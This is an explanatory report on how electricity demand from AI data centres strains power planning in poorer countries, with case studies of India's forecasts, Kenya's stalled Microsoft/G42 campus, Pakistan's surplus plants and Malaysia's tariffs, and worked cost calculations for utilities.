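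The IEA expects data centres to have 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power by 2030, from turbines, engines and fuel cells. Only about a fifth of the American projects had begun clearing land or building by early 2026. If engines supply a third of the total, data centres will buy 5 to 9 GW of them, enough to lengthen waits for the larger models. Engine makers can expand more easily than makers of large turbines because engines don't need single-crystal blades. Caterpillar has said it will double its output of large engines.

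### How far solar can bypass the turbine queue

A utility could get the yearly energy of a 1 GW gas plant from 3 GW of solar panels. The panels would cost about $2.1 billion, and 8 GWh of batteries to move half the power into the evening and night would add $1 billion. The gas plant would cost $2.4 billion, plus about $230 million a year for LNG at $8 per million Btu or $610 million at $21.50. The solar farm could open in a year or two, while a turbine ordered now might not arrive until the early 2030s. But the solar farm would need 30 square kilometres or more of land, which is hard to find in a country as crowded as Bangladesh.

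Whether the utility then still needs the turbine depends on its existing plants. Pakistan, Bangladesh and India can run their underused gas plants in cloudy weeks and save gas the rest of the time, so they need few new turbines for now. Bangladesh has begun to offer incentives for solar panels after spending more than $2 billion to replace lost Qatari gas.

A country with fast-growing factories and little spare capacity has fewer options. Solar power and batteries can meet much of its new demand and reduce the hours its gas plants run, but it still needs enough firm capacity for the worst week of the year. Vietnam is turning partly to coal for this. Other countries could use gas engines, hydropower or imports from neighbours, but fuel supply, rainfall or weak transmission lines limit each of these. Solar power therefore lets such a country order fewer turbines, but it still needs some.

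## How much data-centre load do utilities in poorer countries expect?

In large countries, planners expect data centres to use a small share of national power. India's official forecasts from 2026 range from about 14 to 26 GW by 2031–32, or 4 to 7% of peak demand. But much of this load would be concentrated in a few cities. In a country with a small grid, such as Kenya, one large campus could draw the equivalent of 40% of peak demand. The forecasts are also based largely on developers' requests, which often exceed what they build.

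These forecasts matter mainly to growing industrial economies. They can also affect households waiting for a first connection, because when a small utility builds for a data centre that never opens, it has less money for power lines to villages.

### How a forecast becomes power stations and lines

Large power plants and transmission lines take years to build, so planners have to estimate how much electricity customers will need five to ten years ahead. In India, the main estimate is the *20th Electric Power Survey of India* (2022) by the Central Electricity Authority (CEA), the national planning body for electricity. The CEA estimates each type of use separately, such as homes, irrigation pumps and factories, and adds up the results for each distribution company and state. Power Line (2022) calls this the partial end-use method.

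If planners expect a region's customers to use 10 TWh a year and the wires lose 15% of the power, generators must produce 10 / 0.85, or 11.8 TWh. If average demand is 65% of the peak, the peak is 11.8 TWh / (8,760 hours × 0.65), or about 2.1 GW. A 15% reserve for breakdowns raises the firm capacity needed to about 2.4 GW.

Planners then look for the cheapest mix of plants that can meet demand in every hour. India's ten-year plan accounts for the fact that states reach peak demand at different times and can share plants, according to Indian Infrastructure's *Strategic Framework*. Engineers also model the network and add lines or transformers wherever a single failure would overload the rest. Finally, distribution companies sign contracts for capacity. In India, they must secure all the capacity they need for the next year's peak and 90% for the year after, according to Power Peak Digest's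 *India formalises long-term resource adequacy framework for power sector*.

This works well for millions of small customers because the errors largely cancel out, as when one family buys an air conditioner earlier than expected and another buys one later. The error on a single large data centre has little to offset it, because the data centre either opens or doesn't. If 100 independent projects of 10 MW each have a 50% chance of going ahead, the expected load is 500 MW, with a standard deviation (the typical error) of 10 × √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 50 MW. One project of 1,000 MW with the same chance has the same expected load, but a forecast of 500 MW is certain to be wrong by 500 MW.

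Having many data-centre projects helps less than this suggests, because they all depend on the AI boom and may stall together. The IEA reported that there had been many cancellations in China by early 2026, and that senior officials there had warned against overinvestment.

### Why requests are a poor guide

Texas publishes unusually clear figures on its connection queue, the list of projects that have asked to join the grid. By December 2024 large users had requested 63 GW, about three-quarters of it for data centres. The total was 130 GW four months later. By January 2026 it was over 230 GW, according to the IEA. For comparison, the state's record peak demand is 85 GW.

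If data centres still made up three-quarters of the queue in January, they accounted for about 170 GW of requests in Texas alone. Analysts cited by the IEA estimate that the supply of high-end memory chips limits the world to about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. At that rate, the Texas projects would need the world's entire output of AI servers for nearly seven years.

Developers submit many connection requests because applying usually costs little compared with the value of getting power early. A developer may apply in several places for a single data centre, and some applicants hope to sell a site with a grid connection to someone else. Many also request more power than they will need at first. Worldwide, more than 2,500 GW of projects are stuck in connection queues, including power plants and batteries as well as data centres, according to the IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026).

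Grid operators are responding with larger deposits, stricter deadlines and checks that a project is ready to build. India replaced its procedure for joining the interstate grid in April 2026, and the new one includes rules on bank guarantees, according to Power Peak Digest's *Power Sector News Roundup for April 13, 2026* (2026).

### India's forecasts

India's official forecast rose almost fivefold in 17 months, and officials then gave two conflicting figures. The table shows each forecast as a share of the 380 GW national peak demand that the power ministry expects in 2031–32. These shares are slightly too high because they assume that every data centre draws its full load at the peak.

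| Date of forecast | Expected load by 2031–32 (GW) | Share of national peak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2025 | 5.6 | 1.5% |
| March 2026 | 13.6 | 3.6% |
| July 2026 | 26.3 | 6.9% |
| September 2026 | 17 | 4.5% |

The earliest figure comes from the Ministry of Power's *Regarding the power demand of operational and upcoming data centres in India* (2025), which lists 22 planned sites. The site at Shadnagar, near Hyderabad, accounted for 1.5 GW, so cancelling it would have cut the national forecast by more than a quarter. The government gave parliament the March 2026 figure, according to Rediff's *Data Centre Electricity Demand to Reach 13.56 GW by 2032*.

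In July the ministry nearly doubled that estimate, according to S&P Global's *India power sector to face 26 GW load from AI data centers* (2026). BTW Media reported that the new figure counts projects developers have proposed to state authorities, whether or not they are likely to be built. This makes it more like the Texas queue than a forecast.

Two months later, an official factsheet gave the CEA's figure as 17 GW, according to Prokerala's *India's data centre capacity likely to touch 8 GW by 2030* (2026). The factsheet also put current capacity at 1.57 GW and projected nearly 8 GW by 2030. If that projection holds, India would have to add about 18 GW in roughly two years to reach 26 GW by March 2032, which is more than ten times its current capacity.

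Officials still disagreed in October. The CEA's chairperson, Ghanshyam Prasad, said data-centre capacity could reach 24 to 26 GW or slightly more (Webindia123's *India's data-centre capacity may surge to 24–26 GW* (2026)). A day earlier, a member of the government's policy institute had said data centres could use up to 2% of India's electricity within a decade, compared with about 0.5% now (Webindia123's *Data centres' share in India's electricity use may rise to 2%* (2026)).

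These two statements are hard to reconcile. India expects to need 3,365 TWh of electricity in 2035–36, according to Construction World's *AI and Data Centres Could Raise India's Peak Power Demand*. Two percent of that is 67 TWh, which is what 11 GW of data centres would use running at 70% of capacity. At the same rate, 26.3 GW would use 161 TWh, or nearly 5%.

Developers' announced investment also suggests a lower figure. The factsheet counted $70 billion of data-centre investment under way and another $90 billion announced. The IEA puts the cost of an AI data centre, including its computers, at $40,000 to $50,000 per kW, so the total of $160 billion would pay for 3 to 4 GW. If the announcements cover only buildings and electrical equipment, at perhaps $10,000 per kW, the same money would pay for 16 GW. Building 26.3 GW with AI computers would cost more than $1 trillion.

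Planners don't have a reliable starting point because no national body in India tracks how much electricity data centres use, KNN India reported. ThePrint's *India data centres consume Himachal-sized chunk of power, set to match Jharkhand* (2026) reported that officials told a parliamentary committee in March 2026 that data centres were using 1.02 GW and could need 4 to 5 GW in five years. That projection was about a third of the forecast parliament received the same month.

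### How India is planning for the gap

Prasad said the CEA's demand projections already included the expected growth in data centres. But the ten-year plan the CEA released in March 2026 included only 13.6 GW by 2032, according to ThePrint's *Data centre gold rush risks blackouts* (2026). If all of the ministry's 26.3 GW materialised, India would need to supply another 12.7 GW.

An unexpected 12.7 GW would be manageable for the country as a whole. Peak demand was 250 GW in 2024–25, so reaching 380 GW in seven years means adding almost 19 GW a year, and 12.7 GW is about eight months of that growth. Ordinary forecasting errors are larger. The government expected a peak of 270 GW in 2025–26, but S&P Global's figures imply that it was about 245 GW, a shortfall the power minister blamed on the weather.

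The ministry expects renewables to supply most of the new data centres. If 26.3 GW of data centres used 161 TWh a year, generating that much energy from solar would require about 92 GW of panels in sunny places, plus batteries for the night. India added 43 GW of renewables in the ten months to January 2026, and at that pace 92 GW would take nearly two years to build. At POWERGRID's ratio of 2.9 MVA of transformers per MW of new plant, the solar farms would also need about 270,000 MVA of transformers, which are already in short supply in India.

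The CEA has passed much of the detailed planning to the states. It told states with many data centres to forecast the load and strengthen their generation and networks, ThePrint reported. Pridhvitej Immadi, who heads a distribution company in Andhra Pradesh, said the company had to prepare for possible outages even though the state already had enough power. Outlook Business reported that the CEA would also direct distribution companies to include data centres in their supply plans. The companies would then have to judge which proposed data centres will be built, because they would have to sign contracts for the power.

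### How other countries compare

Data centres account for a much smaller share of electricity demand growth in poorer countries than in the United States, where the IEA expects them to make up around half of growth to 2030. Data centres worldwide are expected to add 465 TWh of demand by then, of which the United States probably accounts for about 200 TWh. If the other 265 TWh were all in emerging economies, it would be about 6% of their demand growth. The true share is lower because Europe and Japan are also building data centres.

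China accounts for most of the growth in data-centre consumption forecast outside the United States, Europe and Japan. In 2025 the IEA forecast that data centres would use about 530 TWh more electricity in 2030 than in 2024, with 240 TWh of the increase in the United States, 175 in China, 45 in Europe and 15 in Japan. That left about 55 TWh for all other countries. Emerging economies other than China are expected to add about 1,600 TWh of electricity demand, so data centres would account for at most 3–4% of that increase.

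India's 26.3 GW alone would use almost three times those 55 TWh, though by 2032 rather than 2030. Either the IEA's forecast is much too low or developers won't build most of the proposed projects on time. The second is more likely because the projects would cost so much.

Data centres can account for a small share of demand across all these countries but a very large share in one of them. This table compares a 1 GW campus at full load with rounded national peak demand from 2024 or 2025. The last column shows how long other customers would take to use the same capacity if the campus never opened and their demand grew by 5% a year.

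| Country | Peak demand (GW) | 1 GW as a share of peak | Time for other demand to absorb 1 GW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| India | 250 | 0.4% | 1 month |
| Brazil | 105 | 1% | 2 months |
| Vietnam | 50 | 2% | 5 months |
| South Africa | 33 | 3% | 7 months |
| Malaysia (peninsula only) | 20 | 5% | 1 year |
| Philippines | 19 | 5% | 13 months |
| Chile | 12 | 8% | 20 months |
| Nigeria | 5 | 20% | 3.7 years |
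| Kenya | 2.4 | 42% | 7 years |

The 5% growth rate is only an illustration. South Africa's demand has hardly grown for years, so its spare capacity could last far longer. In Kenya, developers proposed a campus of up to 1 GW, but the project has stalled.

Malaysia probably faces the largest data-centre load relative to its grid among the middle-income countries in the table. By 2025 its main utility, Tenaga Nasional, had signed agreements to supply data centres with up to about 6 GW, or 30% of the peninsula's peak demand. The IEA counted little more than 6 GW of proposed projects in all of Southeast Asia, so the two totals must be based on different definitions. By mid-2025, developers had asked to connect more than 13 GW of data centres in Brazil, about an eighth of the national peak.

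Forecasting is hardest where a single proposed project is larger than all of a country's existing data centres combined. The IEA found many such proposals in 2025, most of them at a very early stage. In these countries, averaging the high and low forecasts can be especially misleading, because the result may assume that half a campus is built when nobody plans to build half.

### A small national share can overload a city

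Data centres cluster near their customers and the undersea cables that carry internet traffic. Mumbai has ten landing stations for these cables and most of India's large banks. Its data centres use about 250 MW, roughly 5% of the city's peak demand, according to the GRI Institute's *India Data Centres*. The broker PL Capital expects their share to reach about 28% by 2030, compared with 1.6% of demand nationally. According to a forecast in The Star's *India's data centre boom is straining its power grid* (2026), Mumbai's data centres could use a third of the city's electricity.

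Tata Power, one of Mumbai's utilities, expects the city's peak demand to rise by 40% to 6,500 MW by 2031, according to NewKerala's *Tata Power Unveils Rs 15,000 Crore Mumbai Grid Upgrade* (2026). If data centres accounted for 28% of that peak, they would draw about 1,820 MW. That is some 1,570 MW more than today, or about 85% of the expected rise in peak demand. Developers have more than 4 GW of capacity open, under construction or planned in the city, so even this forecast implies that much of it won't be built or fully used by 2031.

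Spare power elsewhere in India helps Mumbai only if the lines into the city can carry it. Tech Policy Press reported that Mumbai's own plants generate roughly 1,800 MW and that the rest of its power comes from outside. New lines need land and permits in one of the world's most crowded cities. A local utility whose forecast included 354 MW for proposed data centres asked to keep using a nearby coal plant. Although the data-centre load is small nationally, it may mean that residents live with the plant's pollution for longer.

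Indian officials are considering whether to direct some data centres to places with less crowded grids or more renewable power, BTW Media reported. This would ease the strain on Mumbai's grid, but a remote campus may need its own long transmission line, which few other customers could use if the company left.

### Building too little, and building for nobody

When a utility builds too little capacity, the data-centre company may be affected first, because it has to wait for power. If the utility connects it anyway, other customers can lose supply when demand is high. Most homes and small factories lack the batteries and generators that keep data centres running through a power cut. Utilities short of power also often cut off rural areas first, since those customers bring in the least money. Newly connected households could therefore lose power because a utility underestimated the demand of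 a data centre hundreds of kilometres away.

If a utility builds capacity for demand that doesn't materialise, someone still has to pay for the idle equipment. At $2,400 per kW and a 12% cost of capital, a 1 GW gas plant costs about $321 million a year for 20 years, even if it never runs. India could spread this over about 1,700 TWh of electricity a year, adding 0.02 cents per kWh. A utility that sells 11 TWh a year, about as much as Kenya's, would have to charge 2.9 cents more per kWh. A home using 500 kWh a year would pay almost $15 more annually.

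A utility often has to pay for a plant even when a private company owns it, because the contract includes capacity payments, which are due whether or not the plant runs. Pakistan contracted for too many power stations in the 2010s, before the AI boom. The capacity payments helped push up electricity prices, and customers who could afford solar panels installed them and bought less from the grid. Other customers then had to cover more of the cost.

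India has recently had a similar scare over demand from hydrogen plants. Planners in the western state of Gujarat expected plants making hydrogen and ammonia with renewable power to need about 9.25 GW by 2031. By the end of 2025 the planners had received one application, for 0.575 GW, Power Peak Digest reported. Reliance Industries won a tender in February 2025 for a transmission line to carry 3 GW to Kandla, a port in the state, but the government withheld the contract because hydrogen developers hadn't applied to use the line. A year later Reliance said it couldn't extend its bid, according to the Central Electricity Authority's *Minutes of the 41st Meeting of National Committee on Transmission* (2026).

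The Central Electricity Authority (2026) reported that the committee recommended cancelling the scheme in July 2026. Waiting for firm applications had prevented a much larger loss, because construction hadn't begun. But engineers had designed another scheme, for 7.5 GW of wind and solar power, around the Kandla line. Redesigning that scheme added 7.32 billion rupees, or nearly 10%, to its estimated cost, mainly for a longer replacement line. The cancellation could also be a mistake, because a new 500 MW application had just arrived and one company still wanted power at Kandla by the end of 2029.

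Equipment planned for one customer can sometimes serve another. India is planning another transmission scheme for hydrogen plants near Visakhapatnam, where Google is developing a large data-centre campus. If the hydrogen plants aren't built, data centres might use some of the capacity. Factories could also use capacity that planners meant for AI.

Developers can take on much of the risk themselves. Near Mumbai, the property company Lodha will pay for all the transmission works needed to serve nearly 3 GW of data centres, according to Digital Terminal's *MERC Clears Dedicated Power Infrastructure for Lodha's Data Centre Hub in Ambernath*. If the data centres never open, Lodha will have paid for the unused lines, but not for any power stations elsewhere that distribution companies may have contracted to supply the site.

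A serious data-centre company could afford to guarantee those costs too. The one-year delay that Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled would cost the owner about $5.4 billion when scaled up to 1 GW. A year's payments on an idle 1 GW gas plant are only 6% of that. A utility can therefore ask for a large deposit or a minimum bill lasting many years without making a good project unprofitable. Speculative applicants would probably drop out, which would make the utility's forecast more accurate.

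## What happens when a data centre connects to a weak grid?

The effect on other customers depends on how much spare power the grid has at the busiest hours and on what the data centre agrees to pay. A new customer can help pay for power stations that stand idle, but if they are already fully used, someone has to build more or other customers will lose supply. Kenya, Pakistan and Malaysia started from very different positions, and there is not yet a clean measurement from any of them of how data centres affect other customers' bills or outages.

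These cases mainly concern growing industrial economies. But Kenya is also connecting hundreds of thousands of customers a year to the same strained grid, many of them homes getting electricity for the first time.

### Kenya's stalled campus

In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 announced a data centre at Olkaria, Kenya, about 100 km north-west of Nairobi. Underground steam drives power stations there day and night. G42 put the initial investment at $1 billion, including internet links, training and a Swahili AI model. The campus would start at 100 MW and might eventually reach 1 GW, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Microsoft and G42 to build geothermal powered data center in Kenya*.

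The $1 billion could not have paid for the larger version. At the IEA's estimate of $40,000 to $50,000 per kW, 1 GW of AI computing would cost $40 to $50 billion, roughly a third of Kenya's yearly economic output. A campus for ordinary cloud services would cost less, but still far more than $1 billion.

The parties had signed only a letter of intent, and by September 2025 the developers had not started construction. Two months later, Ruto told Kenyans in Qatar that the data centre needed 1,000 MW when the whole country had 2,300 MW (Kimani, *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*, 2026). He repeated the point in the spring of 2026, saying Kenya would have to "shut off power for half the country" (Semafor, *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center*, 2026).

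| Measure of Kenya's grid | First phase, 100 MW | Full campus, 1,000 MW |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Installed capacity, about 3,000 MW | 3% | 33% |
| Record peak demand, 2,444 MW | 4% | 41% |
| Yearly electricity sales, 11.4 TWh | 7% | 65% |
| Spare firm capacity at peak, 56 MW | 1.8 times | 18 times |

Ruto's claim is therefore fair for the full campus but greatly exaggerated for the first phase. The sales figures assume that the campus runs at 85% of full load. Some reports put Kenya's installed capacity higher, at 3,840 MW, but that total evidently includes about 600 MW of plants that companies run for their own use.

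Even the first phase would have been hard to supply in the evening. By January 2026 Kenya had 2,495 MW of firm capacity and a record peak demand of 2,439 MW, according to The Standard's *Why power blackouts are the new normal in Kenya*. Later that month, the peak rose slightly. In the year to June, the margin fell to minus 1.5%, according to Business Daily's *How Kenya teetered on the brink of widespread power rationing*.

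Kenya's own policy caused this shortage. The government froze new power plant projects in 2021, and parliament lifted the freeze only in December 2025. Meanwhile, demand grew because of factories, electric vehicles, smaller data centres and about 402,000 new connections in the year to June 2025. If each new customer used 500 kWh a year, those connections would add 0.2 TWh, about a quarter of what the first phase of the campus would use.

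Kenya Power, the national utility, also lost 23.4% of its electricity to poor lines, theft and faulty billing, while the regulator allows 17.5%. Cutting losses to that level would recover about 0.87 TWh a year, more than the 0.74 TWh the first phase would use. People already use some of this power without paying, so the utility's income would gain more than its supply.

### Why the talks failed

A dispute about money probably did more than the power shortage to stop the Kenyan project. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft’s African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026), Microsoft and G42 wanted the government to commit to paying for a certain amount of capacity every year, and the talks broke down when it couldn't promise as much as they asked. Tolomia (2026), in *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling*, and Aimuengheuwa (2026) both make clear that this was computing capacity,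 not electricity. The companies wanted the state as a guaranteed customer for their cloud service.

Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but officials gave Semafor a compatible account. They said the technology ministry had asked the Treasury for funding in 2025 and the Treasury hadn't approved it. Ruto also had a motive to emphasise electricity. He was using the data centre to argue for a $38 billion infrastructure programme, funded partly by selling state assets, and he faces an election in 2027.

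John Tanui, a senior official at the information ministry, said in May 2026 that talks were continuing and that the campus's electricity needs were among the points still unsettled. But Global Finance's *Kenya’s Power Grid Limits Tech Growth* described the project as abandoned, and in September Whitehead (2026), in *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead*, called it Microsoft's most stalled project in Africa. The government was also discussing a 60 MW data centre with a local developer, EcoCloud, which at full load would have used all the spare firm capacity Kenya had in January.

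### Pakistan's offer of idle plants

Pakistan has about 45,000 MW of power stations and a summer peak demand of about 30,000 MW, according to the news report *Pakistan to set aside excess power for AI data centres*. The government owes capacity payments even on idle plants. *Govt allocates 2,000MW for AI data centres, bitcoin mining* (Rana, 2025) reported that in May 2025 the government set aside 2,000 MW for AI data centres and for bitcoin mining, in which computers compete to process transactions in the digital currency. The finance ministry said the plan would turn a financial liability into income.

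To attract such customers, the power ministry proposed in November 2024 to offer data centres, metal smelters and crypto miners cheap power at 22 to 23 rupees per kWh, or about 8 US cents, CW Pakistan reported. Pakistan is borrowing from the IMF and needs its consent for major changes to electricity prices. The IMF worried that a special rate would distort the market.

Pakistan's government asked the IMF three times to approve a discount for the 2,000 MW, without success, according to Dunya News' *Pakistan's crypto mining plan hits roadblock as IMF pushes back*. In September 2026 it still lacked approval for the bitcoin rate and planned to ask again, according to Dunya News' *Power Division considers relief for non-protected domestic electricity consumers* (2026). The discount hasn't started, so it can't have affected other customers.

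Whether the discount would help them depends on the price of fuel. When LNG costs $8 per MMBtu, fuel for a gas plant that burns 7,000 Btu per kWh costs 5.6 cents per kWh. Selling the power at 8 cents leaves 2.4 cents towards payments the government already owes, or about $360 million a year if 2,000 MW of data centres ran at 85% load. At the $21.50 that Asian buyers paid on average during the war, fuel alone costs 15 cents per kWh, and the same contract would lose about $1 billion a year.

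This example assumes that LNG plants supply all the extra power. Pakistan also has coal, nuclear and hydroelectric plants, some much cheaper to run. But the IMF still had good reason to be wary of a low fixed price. A contract that passed changes in fuel costs on to the data centre would remove most of the risk but make the offer less attractive.

Pakistan's surplus is also largest in winter, when few people run air conditioners, whereas a data centre needs power all year. In September 2024 the ministry proposed a six-month winter discount for customers who used more than before, and the IMF approved three months. A winter-only discount would suit bitcoin miners, who can easily stop their machines, better than an AI company that also has to serve customers in summer.

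### Malaysia's higher tariffs

Malaysia's main utility has agreed to supply up to about 6 GW of data centres, and the country is charging them more for electricity. In July 2025 its Energy Commission introduced a tariff based on the voltage at which customers connect, under a principle it calls "User Pays".

Most large data centres were expected to fall into a new ultra-high-voltage category, with an average price of about 60 sen (14 US cents) per kWh. Their bills would rise by 10 to 15%, according to *Data centres in Malaysia to pay 10%–15% more for electricity, analysts say* (Tang, 2025). For a 100 MW site, the extra cost could reach 63 million ringgit (about $15 million) a year. That figure appears to be based on the site running at full load all year.

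The industry objected to the higher electricity rates. An association president said in Free Malaysia Today's *Industries want dialogue with govt over revised electricity rates* (2025) that investors might look elsewhere, and a consultant in The Star's *Malaysia data centres battle higher power costs, unclear pricing* (2025) thought some would wait and see. But the extra $15 million a year is only 0.3 to 0.4% of the $4 to $5 billion it costs to build 100 MW of AI computing. Few companies would choose another country for that reason alone, although the increase matters more to firms that rent out cheaper, ordinary servers.

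Higher prices for data centres don't prove that they pay for the plants and lines they need. In Malaysia, their increase may largely reflect a general one, since the average base tariff rose by 13.6% at the same time, from 39.95 to 45.4 sen. Homes that use 600 kWh a month or less don't pay the retail and fuel adjustment charges, according to The Vibes' *DPM nation unveils new electricity tariff structure to support energy transition goals* (2025). In Newswav's *New electricity tariff relief for millions, but at what cost?*, the head of a Malaysian energy and water research group asked which customers were paying for this relief.

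Customers who pay the fuel adjustment received monthly rebates of 1.1 to 8.9 sen per kWh between August and December 2025 (Energy Commission, 2026). These rebates followed changes in fuel costs, so they aren't evidence that data centres made power cheaper. To measure data centres' effect, the regulator would have to compare what they pay with the cost of the extra plants, lines and fuel the grid needs because of them.

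| | Kenya | Pakistan | Malaysia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planned data-centre load | 100 MW, later 1,000 MW | 2,000 MW, including bitcoin mining | About 6,000 MW |
| Share of peak demand | 4%, later 41% | 7% | 30% |
| Spare plant | Almost none in the evening | Plenty, especially in winter | Utility must plan for rapid growth |
| Price per kWh | No public tariff for the campus | About 8 cents, proposed | About 14 cents |
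| Position in late 2026 | Stalled | No IMF approval for the discount | Tariff in force |

### Can a data centre pay for a better grid?

Most of a utility's costs, such as staff pay and loan repayments for power stations and lines, hardly change with the amount of electricity it sells. A large customer that pays its bills and runs day and night can share those costs. Supporters call such a company an anchor customer. Banks may also lend more readily to a power project if an anchor customer has promised to buy the output, and a line built for a data centre can serve towns along the way.

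How much other people gain depends on the contract and on whether the grid has idle power plants. Suppose a utility sells 10 TWh a year and has fixed costs of $600 million, or 6.0 cents per kWh. A 100 MW data centre at 85% load buys another 0.74 TWh. If existing plants can supply it, the utility spreads the same $600 million over 10.74 TWh, and the fixed cost falls to 5.6 cents per kWh.

If the utility has no spare generating capacity, it might need to build 130 MW, including a reserve. At $2,400 per kW, this would cost $312 million, or about $42 million a year over 20 years at a 12% cost of capital.

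| Situation | Fixed costs ($ million a year) | Sales (TWh) | Fixed cost per kWh (cents) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No data centre | 600 | 10 | 6.0 |
| Data centre uses idle plant | 600 | 10.74 | 5.6 |
| Utility builds a plant for it | 642 | 10.74 | 6.0 |
| Utility builds, but the customer never arrives | 642 | 10 | 6.4 |

A home using 500 kWh a year would save about $2 in the best case and pay about $2 more in the worst. For a textile mill using 10 million kWh, the difference would be about $42,000 either way.

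Building capacity in the hope of attracting a data centre is a poor bet in this example. Before rounding, other customers gain less than 0.03 cents per kWh if the data centre arrives and lose 0.42 cents if it doesn't. They would break even on average only if the chance of it arriving were about 94%. This calculation leaves out jobs, taxes and the chance that other customers' demand will grow enough to use the spare capacity, which could justify more risk in a fast-growing economy.

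The example also assumes that the data centre pays the same share of fixed costs per kWh as everyone else. If it negotiates a discount and pays only 3 cents per kWh towards them, it contributes about $22 million a year. With idle plant, other customers still gain, because their share falls to 5.8 cents. With a new plant, their share rises to 6.2 cents. To leave them no worse off in that case, the data centre has to pay at least 5.6 cents per kWh towards fixed costs, plus its fuel and any new lines.

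The length of the contract matters too. If the data centre leaves after ten years, the utility still owes $236 million of the original $312 million, because the early payments on a loan at 12% are mostly interest. A ten-year contract with no exit fee therefore protects other customers for only half the life of the debt.

Ghana built the Akosombo dam in the 1960s with an American-owned aluminium smelter as its anchor customer, and the smelter owners' promise to buy power helped secure the loans. But the contract fixed a very low price for decades, and Ghana had to renegotiate it in the 1980s. The deal helped finance a large power station but not the local lines that homes needed, and most Ghanaians still had no electricity at the end of that decade.

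Kenya's project would have been a weaker anchor customer because Microsoft and G42 wanted an anchor customer of their own. If the Treasury had guaranteed the data centre's income and the data centre had then paid Kenya Power, Kenyan taxpayers would have provided part of the money supporting the grid. The government would have received cloud services in return, but it would also have taken on the risk that Microsoft and G42 couldn't find enough other buyers.

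### Keeping a small grid steady

A large data centre can destabilise a grid even when the grid has enough power. If the data centre suddenly disconnects, generators briefly produce more power than customers are using, and the grid's frequency rises. Power plants then have to reduce their output within seconds, or safety equipment may start switching them off.

In July 2024 a fault on a power line in Virginia prompted about 60 data centres to switch to their backup supplies almost at once, removing about 1,500 MW of demand. The grid coped, partly because it is one of the largest in the world. If a 1 GW campus in Kenya did the same at peak, the country would suddenly lose almost 30% of its total demand (counting the campus's own), and a national blackout would be likely. Losing just the 100 MW first phase would matter more late at night, when total demand is lower.

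A utility can require a data centre to stay connected through brief faults and to change its load gradually. On-site batteries make both easier. Meeting these requirements costs little compared with the computers, but the utility needs engineers who can test, before the data centre opens, whether it meets them.

### Who is cut off first

When demand exceeds supply, grid operators usually switch off whole feeders, the lines that each serve a district, because most utilities can't turn off individual homes remotely. Operators often spare feeders that serve hospitals or government buildings and rotate the outages among the rest.

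Pakistan cuts supply more often in areas where the utility loses over 20% of its power, the country's power secretary said in ProPakistani's *IMF denies cheap electricity for crypto mining data centers in Pakistan* (2025). This limits the utility's financial losses, but a family that pays every bill can lose power because of neighbours who don't pay. It also explains how a country with thousands of megawatts of idle capacity can have regular outages. A data centre with its own line and few losses would normally avoid these cuts, so connecting one would do little to help homes in high-loss areas.

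Kenya's President William Ruto said in November 2025 that some areas had to go without power between 5 pm and 10 pm so that others could have it, according to The Standard's *Blackout Wednesday*. The extent of this rationing is disputed. KenGen, the state power producer, reported no cuts on the day that October when demand reached a record peak, according to The Standard's *While state agencies slept on the job, Kenya dipped into energy crisis*. Business Daily later reported that Kenya Power had rationed electricity in some regions on several evenings.

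Keeping a data centre running during such a shortage means cutting power to more homes. If each home uses 300 watts in the evening, an 85 MW data centre uses as much power as about 280,000 homes. The data centre's owner will usually ask for a guaranteed supply, and may get it because it pays more and can threaten to leave. A regulator can settle this beforehand by publishing the order of disconnection and requiring data centres with their own backup power to be disconnected first.

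### Rules that protect other customers

Minimum payments deal with the risk that a customer arrives late or leaves early. In the worked example, the utility could charge the data centre $42 million a year whether or not it used any power, and require a bank guarantee for the remaining debt. This would keep other customers' fixed costs from rising to 6.4 cents. Each year, the owner would pay only about 1% of what it costs to build 100 MW of AI computing.

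A small country may find it hard to insist on such terms. Data-centre companies will pay a lot to open sooner where demand is strong, but Kenya was competing for a project whose sponsors considered it too risky without a state guarantee.

A separate tariff, such as Malaysia's ultra-high-voltage category, lets the regulator charge data centres for the costs they cause without raising prices for every factory. Higher fixed charges also help because they bring in money even when a customer uses little electricity. Pakistan introduced an optional industrial tariff with higher fixed charges and lower unit rates in 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *New industrial power tariff optional* (2026). Firms that run day and night have the most reason to choose it, and those with uneven use can keep their old rates.

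Regulators can also require a data centre to add as much generation as it uses, but it matters when that generation is available. Kamau reports in *Kenya Power seeks new electricity producers to avert blackouts* that Kenya has surplus solar and wind power by day and a large shortfall in the evening. A data centre that paid for new solar panels could match its yearly consumption and still make the evening shortage worse. A promise to run on geothermal power could also worsen that shortage if the power comes from existing plants. Olkaria's stations already supply other customers at night, and those customers would need a replacement.

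A data centre with on-site generation can avoid using the grid. The Greek company Amaco Energy Group has proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre of this kind in Mombasa (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). The data centre wouldn't cause evening outages, but it wouldn't help pay Kenya Power's fixed costs either.

Agreements to reduce load at peak times can replace some new power plants. An AI data centre loses a lot when it stops because its computers are expensive. Spread over five years of continuous running, a cost of $45,000 per kW comes to roughly $1 for each kWh of lost computing. A gas engine at $800 per kW costs about $107 per kW a year at a 12% cost of capital, before fuel. Paying the data centre to cut its load is therefore cheaper than building the engine if the grid is short of power for less than about 100 hours a year.

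Malaysia gives large users a milder incentive through time-of-use prices, with a peak period from 2 pm to 10 pm on weekdays. The peak covers only 40 of the week's 168 hours. A data centre could move some work, such as training models, outside those hours, but it has to answer users' requests when they arrive.

Kenya's shortage lasts five hours every evening, or more than 1,800 hours a year, and few owners would leave their computers idle for that long. Batteries would suit Kenya better. A 100 MW data centre would need 500 MWh of storage to stay off the grid from 5 pm to 10 pm. At Ember's estimate of $125 per kWh, that would cost about $63 million, or 6% of the investment that Microsoft and G42 announced. The batteries could charge on surplus solar and wind power during the day, provided the lines to Olkaria could carry it.

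## How does the supply of power shape where AI computing is built?

Companies build AI data centres mainly where they can get a lot of power quickly, which so far has mostly been the United States. They care more about how soon they can get power than about what it costs, so cheap electricity alone won't bring many data centres to poorer countries. Even a country with plenty of power needs American chips, and in November 2026 the American government made it harder for several host countries in Asia to get them.

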